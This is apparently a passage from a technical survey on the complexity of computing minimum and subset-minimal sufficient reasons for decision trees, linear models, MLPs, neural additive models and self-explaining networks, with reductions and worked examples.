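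For the input (1,1,1), the example tree has two leaves with output 0, whose difference sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. The subset-minimal hitting sets are {1}, which is the smallest, and {2,3}. These are also the network's subset-minimal sufficient reasons. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) use the same correspondence between paths and the changes that alter a decision in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*.

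A network may have exponentially many difference sets, but a tree has at most one for each leaf. An algorithm can therefore list them all and solve a single hitting-set problem, without the repeated rounds of proposals and counterexamples. That problem is still NP-hard, but repeatedly picking the feature that hits the most remaining sets gives a hitting set at most 1 + ln m times as large as the minimum, where m is the number of difference sets. For a tree with 1,000 leaves of the opposite class, this factor is at most about eight. For networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP.

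How hard it is to approximate a minimum sufficient reason depends on the exact guarantee required. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) considers sets of features that only have to preserve the output with some probability. The paper shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees where a very small set preserves the output with high probability from trees where every set that preserves it with even moderate probability contains almost all the features.

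### The reduction from dominating sets

Deciding whether a tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features is in NP, because the set of features is a certificate that the linear-time check can verify. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem on directed graphs. That problem asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices such that every vertex outside the set has an incoming edge from a vertex inside it. It is NP-complete even for graphs without directed cycles.

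The reduction turns such a graph into a tree with one feature per vertex. For the graph a → b → c → d, the tree is:

1. Test d. If it is 0, test c and output its value.
2. If d is 1, test c. If it is 0, test b and output its value.
3. If c is 1, test b. If it is 0, test a and output its value.
4. If b is 1, test a and output its value.

On the all-ones input, every test gives 1 and so does the output. Four leaves have output 0:

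| Path to the leaf | Difference set |
|---|---|
| d = 0, c = 0 | {c,d} |
| d = 1, c = 0, b = 0 | {b,c} |
| d = 1, c = 1, b = 0, a = 0 | {a,b} |
| d = 1, c = 1, b = 1, a = 0 | {a} |

Every sufficient reason must contain a. Feature c hits both remaining sets, {c,d} and {b,c}, so {a,c} is a minimum reason. The set {a,b,d} also hits everything, and it is subset-minimal because dropping any of its features leaves a set unhit. The deletion algorithm returns {a,b,d} if it tries to drop c first. In the graph, {a,c} and {a,b,d} are both dominating sets, and vertex a belongs to every dominating set because it has no incoming edge.

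The vertices of a general graph without cycles can be ordered so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one. The tree tests the vertices from last to first and outputs 1 if every test gives 1. At the first vertex v that gives 0, the tree instead tests the predecessors of v, the vertices with an edge to v. It outputs 1 as soon as one of them is 1, and 0 if they are all 0. No path tests a feature twice, because the predecessors of v come before v in the order and the tree has so far tested only v and later vertices. The tree has one inner node for each vertex and one for each edge, so the construction takes polynomial time.

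Each vertex v produces exactly one leaf with output 0, and the difference set of that leaf consists of v and its predecessors. A set of features hits it exactly when the corresponding set of vertices contains v or a vertex with an edge to v. The sufficient reasons for the all-ones input are therefore exactly the dominating sets of the graph, with the same sizes. (Barceló and colleagues prove the two directions separately, by following a completion through the tree.)

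### Which trees are easier

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study which properties of a tree make its minimum reasons easy to find. As with networks, one can check every set of at most k of the n features, but this takes about n^k checks, which is feasible only when k is very small. An algorithm whose running time is some function of k times a fixed power of the tree's size would be far better for larger k. Such an algorithm probably does not exist, because the problem is W[2]-hard, and theorists believe that no W[2]-hard problem has an algorithm of this form.

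The proof is a reduction from the hitting-set problem. Given a collection of sets, it constructs a tree that outputs 1 on exactly those inputs whose ones form a set in the collection. The sufficient reasons for the all-zeros input are then exactly the hitting sets of the collection. The smallest reason is therefore as large as the smallest hitting set, so the hardness carries over with k unchanged. The tree tests features in the same order on every path, so requiring a fixed order does not make trees easier to explain.

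A minimum sufficient reason is easier to compute when the tree has few leaves of either class. Suppose only m leaves have the opposite class from x. Each has a difference set, the features on which x conflicts with the path to that leaf, and a sufficient reason must include a feature from every difference set. An algorithm can go through the n features one at a time and record the fewest needed to hit each combination of difference sets. This takes about 2^m × n steps, which is little work for m = 10 even if the tree has thousands of other leaves. Ordyniak and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers trees with few leaves of the same class as x, by translating the tree into a circuit.

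Minimum reasons are also easier to compute when a tree has a small "split number", which measures how many features occur both inside and outside a subtree. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding them when the split number stays below a fixed bound, even if the reasons guarantee the decision only with a given probability. The trees built from graphs reuse the same features in many places, so their split number can be large.

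### The path itself as an explanation

People often explain a tree's decision by listing the tests on the path from the root to the leaf. The features on that path form a sufficient reason, but it may be much larger than necessary. In the tree for the graph a → b → c → d, the path of the all-ones input tests all four features, but two are enough.

The redundancy can be far worse, and every tree for some functions has it. Any tree for "x1 or x2 or … or xn" must test every feature on the all-zeros input, since changing any one of them would change the output. Let xi be the last feature tested. The input in which only xi is 1 follows the same path until that test, so the tree also tests all n features on this input, although {i} alone is sufficient. Izza and colleagues prove that such redundancy occurs for some functions even in the smallest possible trees, and can be arbitrarily large.

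This redundancy is also common in practice. *On Explaining Decision Trees (2020)* finds a redundant test on one of the three paths of a two-feature tree from a machine-learning textbook. Izza and colleagues also examine a tree from software for learning small, interpretable trees, in which one path tests five features although two are enough to determine the decision. They find redundant paths in trees from several learning algorithms and in many published examples, and conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. However, they show that a polynomial-time algorithm can remove the redundancy and takes negligible time in practice.

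Shrinking the path gives a subset-minimal reason, but a minimum reason may contain features that are not on the path. In a tree for "x1 or (x2 and x3)", the input (1,1,1) reaches its leaf after testing only x2 and x3. Neither feature can be removed, so the result is {2,3}, while the minimum reason is {1}. The larger reason has the advantage of applying to every input that reaches the same leaf, including (0,1,1), for which {1} is not sufficient. This is why Izza and colleagues look only for reasons on the path. They also state these reasons as path conditions, such as "x1 is at most 10", which cover more inputs than exact values do.

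### The three model types compared

| Model | Check a set | Find a subset-minimal reason | Is there a reason with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | linear time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| MLP | coNP-complete | no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP | Σ2p-complete |

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy for linear models because the free features contribute separately, and for trees because the leaves list all possible outcomes. Neither holds for an MLP, where many hidden units share the same features and a value that lowers one unit may raise another. The results in the column for subset-minimal reasons follow from those in the column for checks, since the deletion algorithm makes n checks and recognising a constant network is already hard.

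Finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes harder from linear models to trees, and again from trees to MLPs. In a linear model, the value of fixing a feature does not depend on which other features are fixed, so sorting the features by value is enough. In a tree, it does depend on them. In the example with a, b, c and d, the features b and c each hit two difference sets, but once a reason contains a, adding b hits only one more while adding c still hits two. In an MLP, even verifying a proposed set is hard. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) explain the rise from NP to Σ2p in the same way in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*.

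Models that look as simple as trees can lack these advantages. A decision set is a list of rules such as "if x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, output 1", with a default output for inputs that match no rule. Several rules may apply to the same input, while each input reaches only one leaf of a tree. Ordyniak and colleagues find that even subset-minimal reasons are coNP-hard to compute for decision sets, including those with at most three conditions per rule, because checking whether every input matches some rule is the tautology problem for DNF formulas. The same is true of a majority vote among many decision trees, even if every tree has a small fixed size.

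### Other questions give other rankings

Finding minimum sufficient reasons is harder for decision trees than for linear models, but the order reverses for other questions, such as how many completions of a set have output 1. Barceló and colleagues study this question too. For a tree, the answer is the total number of completions that reach the remaining leaves with output 1. For a linear model, finding the answer amounts to counting the subsets of a list of numbers whose sum is below a bound. This problem is complete for #P, the class of problems that count the certificates of an NP question, and counting completions is just as hard for MLPs.

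Bassan and colleagues study "global" sufficient reasons, which explain a model as a whole. Such a reason is a set of features whose values, whatever they are, determine the output. The smallest one is easy to find for trees, but deciding whether there is one with at most k features is coNP-complete for linear models and MLPs. For linear models, it is hard to tell whether a feature with a small weight ever affects the output. Suppose the weights are positive integers, one additional feature has weight 1, and the output is 1 when the total is at least T + 1. The additional feature changes the output on some input exactly when some of the other weights add up to T, and deciding this is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

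Global reasons for networks are easier to compute than reasons for one decision. The smallest global reason contains exactly the features that affect the output on some input. It is therefore the only subset-minimal global reason, and the deletion algorithm finds it with one verifier call per feature. The order in which the algorithm tests the features does not matter.

### Converting a network into a tree

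Every entry in the table measures cost against the size of the model. It would be a mistake to conclude that one can make a network easier to explain by turning it into a tree, because the tree may be exponentially larger. Take the function

(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2) or … or (am and bm).

A network with m hidden units relu(ai + bi − 1) and a threshold on their sum can compute whether both binary features are 1 in at least one of m pairs (ai, bi). A decision tree for the same function needs at least 2^m leaves. The function is 0 on each of the 2^m inputs in which exactly one feature of each pair is 0, and the tree can output 0 only after testing a feature with value 0 in every pair. The zeros found along the path identify the input, so no two of these inputs reach the same leaf. For m = 50, the network has 100 features and 50 hidden units, while the tree has more than 10^15 leaves.

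A check on that tree would still take time linear in the tree's size, but that size is 10^15. The conversion only moves the difficulty from the check to the size of the model. It still helps when the tree is small, as it is for "x1 or (x2 and x3)".

Converting a linear model into a decision tree can also make it much larger. For example, a model that outputs 1 when at least ten of its 20 binary features are 1 needs a tree with at least 184,756 leaves. Each input with exactly ten ones must have its own leaf, because the tree has to test all ten ones before it can output 1. Ordyniak and colleagues convert a majority vote of trees into a single tree by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the previous one. This preserves the function but multiplies the numbers of leaves, so ten trees with 20 leaves each can become one tree with about ten trillion.

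### What the comparison measures

Barceló and colleagues use the complexity of explanation questions, such as finding a minimum sufficient reason, as a formal proxy for interpretability. They call one class of models "strictly more c-interpretable" than another for a given question if answering it for the first class falls in a lower complexity class. By this definition, trees and linear models are both more interpretable than MLPs for minimum reasons, which agrees with common opinion. They do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, since most others refer to what people find understandable. They present their work as a test of whether a formal notion matches popular belief, and note that the ranking depends on the questions asked.

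A reason that is easy to compute may still be hard for a person to use. For example, a linear model might have 1,000 features, each with weight 1, and output 1 when at least half of them are 1. For the all-ones input, the greedy algorithm finds a minimum reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 500 features.

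## Networks restricted so that minimum reasons are easier to find

Linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than MLPs because their structure limits how features can combine, and restricting the network might have the same effect. Building it as a sum of one-feature networks greatly reduces the computation needed to find minimum reasons. Limiting the number of layers, the size of the weights or the length of the reason does not make minimum reasons easy to find in the worst case.

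### Fewer layers and smaller weights

Barceló and colleagues note that all their lower bounds for MLPs hold for a small, fixed number of layers. The proof from Shortest Implicant Core needs two hidden layers, and the direct reduction from "there is, for all" questions needs only one. That reduction replaces each "there is" variable with two features, pi and qi. The network must output 1 when every pair contains a 1 and at least one of T terms is true. One hidden unit per term detects whether the term is true, as in the proof that the sufficiency check is coNP-complete. For each pair, another unit, relu(1 − pi − qi), is 1 when both features are 0. The network outputs 1 when

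(sum of the term units) − T × (sum of the pair units) − 1 ≥ 0.

If both features of some pair are 0, the left-hand side is at most T − T − 1, so the output is 0. Otherwise the output is 1 exactly when some term is true. The minimum-reason question is therefore Σ2p-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

Restricting the weights to small values does not make minimum reasons easier to find either. Replacing the weight T with T copies of each pair unit makes every weight −1, 0 or 1. The "there is, for all" question stays Σ2p-complete when each term has at most three literals, and this limit keeps every bias between −2 and 1.

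In a binarized network, each weight and each unit output can take only two values. In their work on additive models, Bassan and colleagues list these networks among the hard cases, but the proofs they cite are for ReLU units. The construction above fills part of this gap. Its hidden units output only 0 or 1 on 0/1 inputs, so threshold units can replace them. But it uses zero weights, so it does not cover networks in which every weight must be 1 or −1.

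Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change that alters a decision is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the weights have few digits and a standard type of assumption about parameterized complexity classes holds. They do not prove a similar result for minimum reasons.

### Short reasons and narrow layers

A user may care only about short reasons, so a running time that grows steeply only with the size k of the reason might be acceptable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if it has an algorithm of the kind discussed for decision trees, which runs in time f(k) times a fixed power of the instance's size, for some function f. Vertex Cover has such an algorithm, with f(k) = 2^k. Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other, is hard for a class called W[1], so most theorists believe it has no such algorithm.

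In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) mainly study how to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, but they also reduce Clique to the minimum-reason question. Each vertex becomes a feature, and each edge between u and v becomes a hidden unit relu(xu + xv − 1), which is 1 when both features are 1. The network outputs 1 when at least k(k − 1)/2 of these units are 1, the number of edges among k vertices that are all joined to each other.

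With k = 3 and a graph whose edges are ab, bc, ac and cd, the threshold is three, and all four units are 1 on the all-ones input. Fixing a, b and c keeps three units at 1 whatever the value of d, so {a,b,c} is a sufficient reason. The set {b,c,d} is not sufficient, because setting a to 0 leaves only two units at 1. In general, when the free features are all 0, only the units for edges between fixed vertices are 1, so k features are sufficient exactly when their vertices form a clique.

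These networks have one hidden layer, weights of 0 and 1, and biases that depend only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when depth, weights, biases and the size of the reason are all small. This rules out fixed-parameter algorithms under the usual assumptions, but classically the result shows only NP-hardness, which is weaker than Σ2p-hardness.

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a minimum sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of features, since an algorithm can try every set of features and every completion of each set. For 20 binary features, that takes 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) runs of the network. They also list network width as a parameter that makes the problem tractable, but their width includes the input layer, so this is the same result.

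Narrow hidden layers alone are not enough. Let the features choose among positive integers, let s be the sum of the chosen ones, and take two hidden units:

h1 = relu(s − T)

h2 = relu(T − s)

output 1 when h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The output is 0 only when s equals T. If x chooses all the integers and their total exceeds T, the empty set is sufficient exactly when no choice of integers adds up to T. This is the complement of the subset-sum problem, so even checking sufficiency is coNP-hard with two hidden units.

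This proof needs large weights. If the first hidden layer is narrow and its weights come from a few fixed values, the minimum-reason question can be answered in polynomial time. Features with the same weights and the same value in x are interchangeable, so only the number of each kind in a set matters. However, the exponent is impractically large. Two hidden units with weights −1, 0 and 1 already allow 18 kinds of feature, so the number of different sets to consider can grow as the 18th power of n. Trained networks also rarely give two features identical weights.

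### Monotonic networks

In a monotonic network, raising a feature never lowers the score, and non-negative weights guarantee this. If the output on x is 1, a set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the output stays 1 with every free feature at its lowest allowed value. Checking sufficiency therefore takes one run of the network, and the deletion algorithm needs no verifier.

Finding a minimum reason is still hard. The network that Adolfi and colleagues build from a graph has no negative weights, so deciding whether there is a reason of at most a given size is NP-complete for monotonic networks, as it is for decision trees. A second reduction, from dominating set, produces networks in which raising a feature never raises the output, so checking whether a set of features is sufficient is just as easy. For these networks, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason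 within a constant factor of the minimum size unless W[1]-hard problems have fixed-parameter algorithms.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small network, called a component, and adds up the results:

score = β0 + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn), output 1 when the score is at least 0.

If all features are 0 or 1, each component takes only two values, so the NAM is equivalent to a linear model. With real-valued features, the NAM is more general, because each component can be any curve that a network can compute.

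Suppose the output on x is 1 and each free feature can change by at most ε. A feature's drop is the difference between its component's value at x and the component's lowest value within that range. As with the losses in Refaeli and colleagues' networks, a set is sufficient exactly when the drops of the free features add up to at most the score at x. The drops work like the gains in a linear model, so the features with the largest drops form a minimum reason. Unlike in a linear model, though, the drops are not known in advance, because finding a component's lowest value is itself a verification problem.

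Bassan and colleagues avoid computing the drops exactly, since sorting the features requires only the order of the drops. The table gives an example with four features and an intercept β0 of −4. The first ranges come from a quick, incomplete verifier.

| Feature | Value at x | Lowest value | Drop | First range for the drop | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
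| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The first stage narrows the ranges by binary search until they no longer overlap. At first, the range for feature 2 overlaps those for features 3 and 4. The verifier proves that component 2 never falls below 1, so its drop is at most 1. It also finds that component 2 can fall below 1.25, so the drop is more than 0.75. It then proves that component 4 never falls below 0.4, so that drop is at most 0.6. These bounds establish the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Each query concerns a single component, and the searches for different features can run in parallel.

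The second stage finds the shortest sufficient prefix of this order, again by binary search. The score at x is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 3. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the lowest score is 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the set is sufficient. With only feature 1 fixed, the lowest score is −0.5, so the set is not sufficient. The minimum reason is therefore {1,3}. Equivalently, the four drops add up to 7.5 and the score can fall by only 3, so the fixed features must account for at least 4.5.

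These checks must be run on the whole NAM because the ranges do not always settle them. With only feature 1 fixed, for example, the other drops add up to between 2.15 and 4.6, and the decision holds only if the total is at most 3. Monotonicity makes binary search valid here, so about log2 n checks are enough.

### Results on three datasets

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on the HELOC data, breast tumour data and loan repayment data (CREDIT). Each component had three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. They compared the method with the deletion algorithm, run with a fixed order and with an order based on sensitivity. The table gives average sizes and times over 50 inputs.

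| Dataset | Features | ε | NAM method | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.00 in 36 s | 16.58 in 635 s | 16.27 in 637 s |
| CREDIT | 20 | 0.5 | 3.76 in 133 s | 12.42 in 474 s | 3.82 in 408 s |
| HELOC | 23 | 0.5 | 5.59 in 318 s | 15.60 in 146 s | 9.45 in 250 s |

The method found much smaller reasons in most comparisons, but on CREDIT, deleting features in sensitivity order gave reasons that were on average within a tenth of a feature of the minimum size. Both deletion runs were faster than the method on HELOC. On the tumour data, the deletion runs averaged more than the 600-second time limit, so many of them probably timed out, which would have made their reasons larger.

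They also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the component. This took only 5 seconds on CREDIT and 7 on HELOC and gave smaller sets, but just 31% and 25% of those sets passed the verifier's check. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a component, which makes the method underestimate the drop.

Sorting takes longest when two drops are almost equal. In a test with two nearly identical components, sorting took 0.08 seconds with a bias difference of 1, but 37 seconds with a difference of 10^−7. On the real datasets, the smallest gap that mattered was about 10^−8, and three verifier calls per feature were often enough, partly because when the verifier disproves a bound, its counterexample often lies close to the component's lowest point, which narrows the range quickly.

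### How hard the problem remains

Finding a NAM's minimum reason takes a number of verifier calls at most proportional to the number of bits in the model's description, even with near-ties. The lowest value of a component is the solution of a linear program built from its weights, so it has a limited number of digits and binary search can find it exactly. For general MLPs, no polynomial number of calls is enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

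The problem is still not easy, because a component with several layers can be hard to minimise even with only one feature. A single real number can encode a long list of binary digits, which the layers can extract one by one. Further layers can use the digits as an assignment to a formula's variables and count the clauses it satisfies. Finding the component's highest value therefore solves the maximum-satisfiability problem.

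Bassan and colleagues reduce this problem to finding the size of a minimum reason. For a formula with m clauses, they use m² copies of the component with the sign reversed and set the score at x to m². With three clauses, there are nine copies and the score is 9. If the best assignment satisfies three more clauses than the one x encodes, each copy has a drop of 3, so three copies can be free and a minimum reason has six features. If it satisfies only two more, four copies can be free and a minimum reason has five. The size of the reason therefore gives the answer to the satisfiability problem. Bassan and colleagues derive from this that the number of calls must grow at least logarithmically with the size of the model in the worst case.

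This hardness arises only when components have more than one hidden layer. The graph of a component with one hidden layer consists of straight segments with at most one bend per hidden unit, so its lowest value lies at a bend or at an end of the allowed range. A program can evaluate each component at these points to find exactly how far it can drop, sort the components by drop, and find a minimum reason in polynomial time without a verifier.

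As Bassan and colleagues point out, NAMs are the reverse of monotonic networks: the check is hard, but sorting replaces the search.

### What a sum of components cannot express

The drawback of a NAM is that one feature's effect on the score cannot depend on another feature. For example, no NAM can output 1 exactly when one of two binary features is 1 and the other is 0. That would require scores of at least 0 for (1,0) and (0,1) and negative scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the two pairs of scores have the same sum, since each sum contains every component value once and the intercept twice.

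The NAMs in the experiments classified 97% of cases correctly on the tumour data, 95% on CREDIT and 69% on HELOC. How much accuracy the restriction loses depends on how much better a network with interactions would do on the same data. Refaeli and colleagues' networks allow interactions within small groups of features, but require more computation.

The result is also weaker with more than two classes. A NAM then has one score per class, and the predicted class's lead over any single rival is still a sum of one-feature terms, so the method finds a minimum reason for beating that rival. Bassan and colleagues propose applying it to the lead over the best rival as well. That lead is not a sum of one-feature terms, because one feature may matter most against one rival and a second against another, so there may be no single order of the features that produces a minimum reason.

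### Networks trained to output a reason

A network can also be trained to output a reason with each prediction, so no search is needed afterwards. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call their version sufficient subset training. The network's second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features whose numbers reach a threshold form the proposed reason S.

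During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second time, the features in S keep their values and the others take different ones. Training minimises the sum of three terms, with weights that control the balance:

- The prediction loss is the usual penalty for assigning the wrong class.
- The faithfulness loss penalises a second prediction that differs from the first.
- The cardinality loss adds up the numbers in the second output, which pushes S to be small.

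Without the third term, the network could always return the full set of features.

The replacement values determine what kind of sufficiency the training encourages. They can be random samples or a fixed baseline, such as the token a language model uses for a missing word. They can also come from an adversarial attack, which searches within a radius of x for values that change the prediction. Sufficiency under a fixed baseline is a much weaker condition than a sufficient reason must meet, since one run of the network is enough to check a set. Even so, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set for a trained ReLU network is NP-complete.

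A trained network of this kind returns its prediction and its reason in a single run. In tests on image and language classification, it produced concise sets much faster than methods that search after training, with comparable predictive performance. Training also includes the kind of mixed inputs used to test sufficiency, so the network's behaviour on them is less arbitrary than an ordinary network's.

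The method is fast, but it does not guarantee that S is sufficient. The faithfulness loss favors sets that are sufficient on the training data, so a set proposed for a new input may have a counterexample. Even the adversarial version trains only against the changes that its attack finds. S is also not guaranteed to be minimum, or even subset-minimal. The method requires a specially trained network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

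When the network is small enough to verify, a verifier can restore part of the guarantee. One check can prove that the proposed reason S is sufficient, and the deletion algorithm can then start from S instead of from all the features. For an image of 784 pixels and a proposed reason of 50 pixels, this takes 51 checks instead of 784, but each check may be slow because it leaves most of the pixels free.
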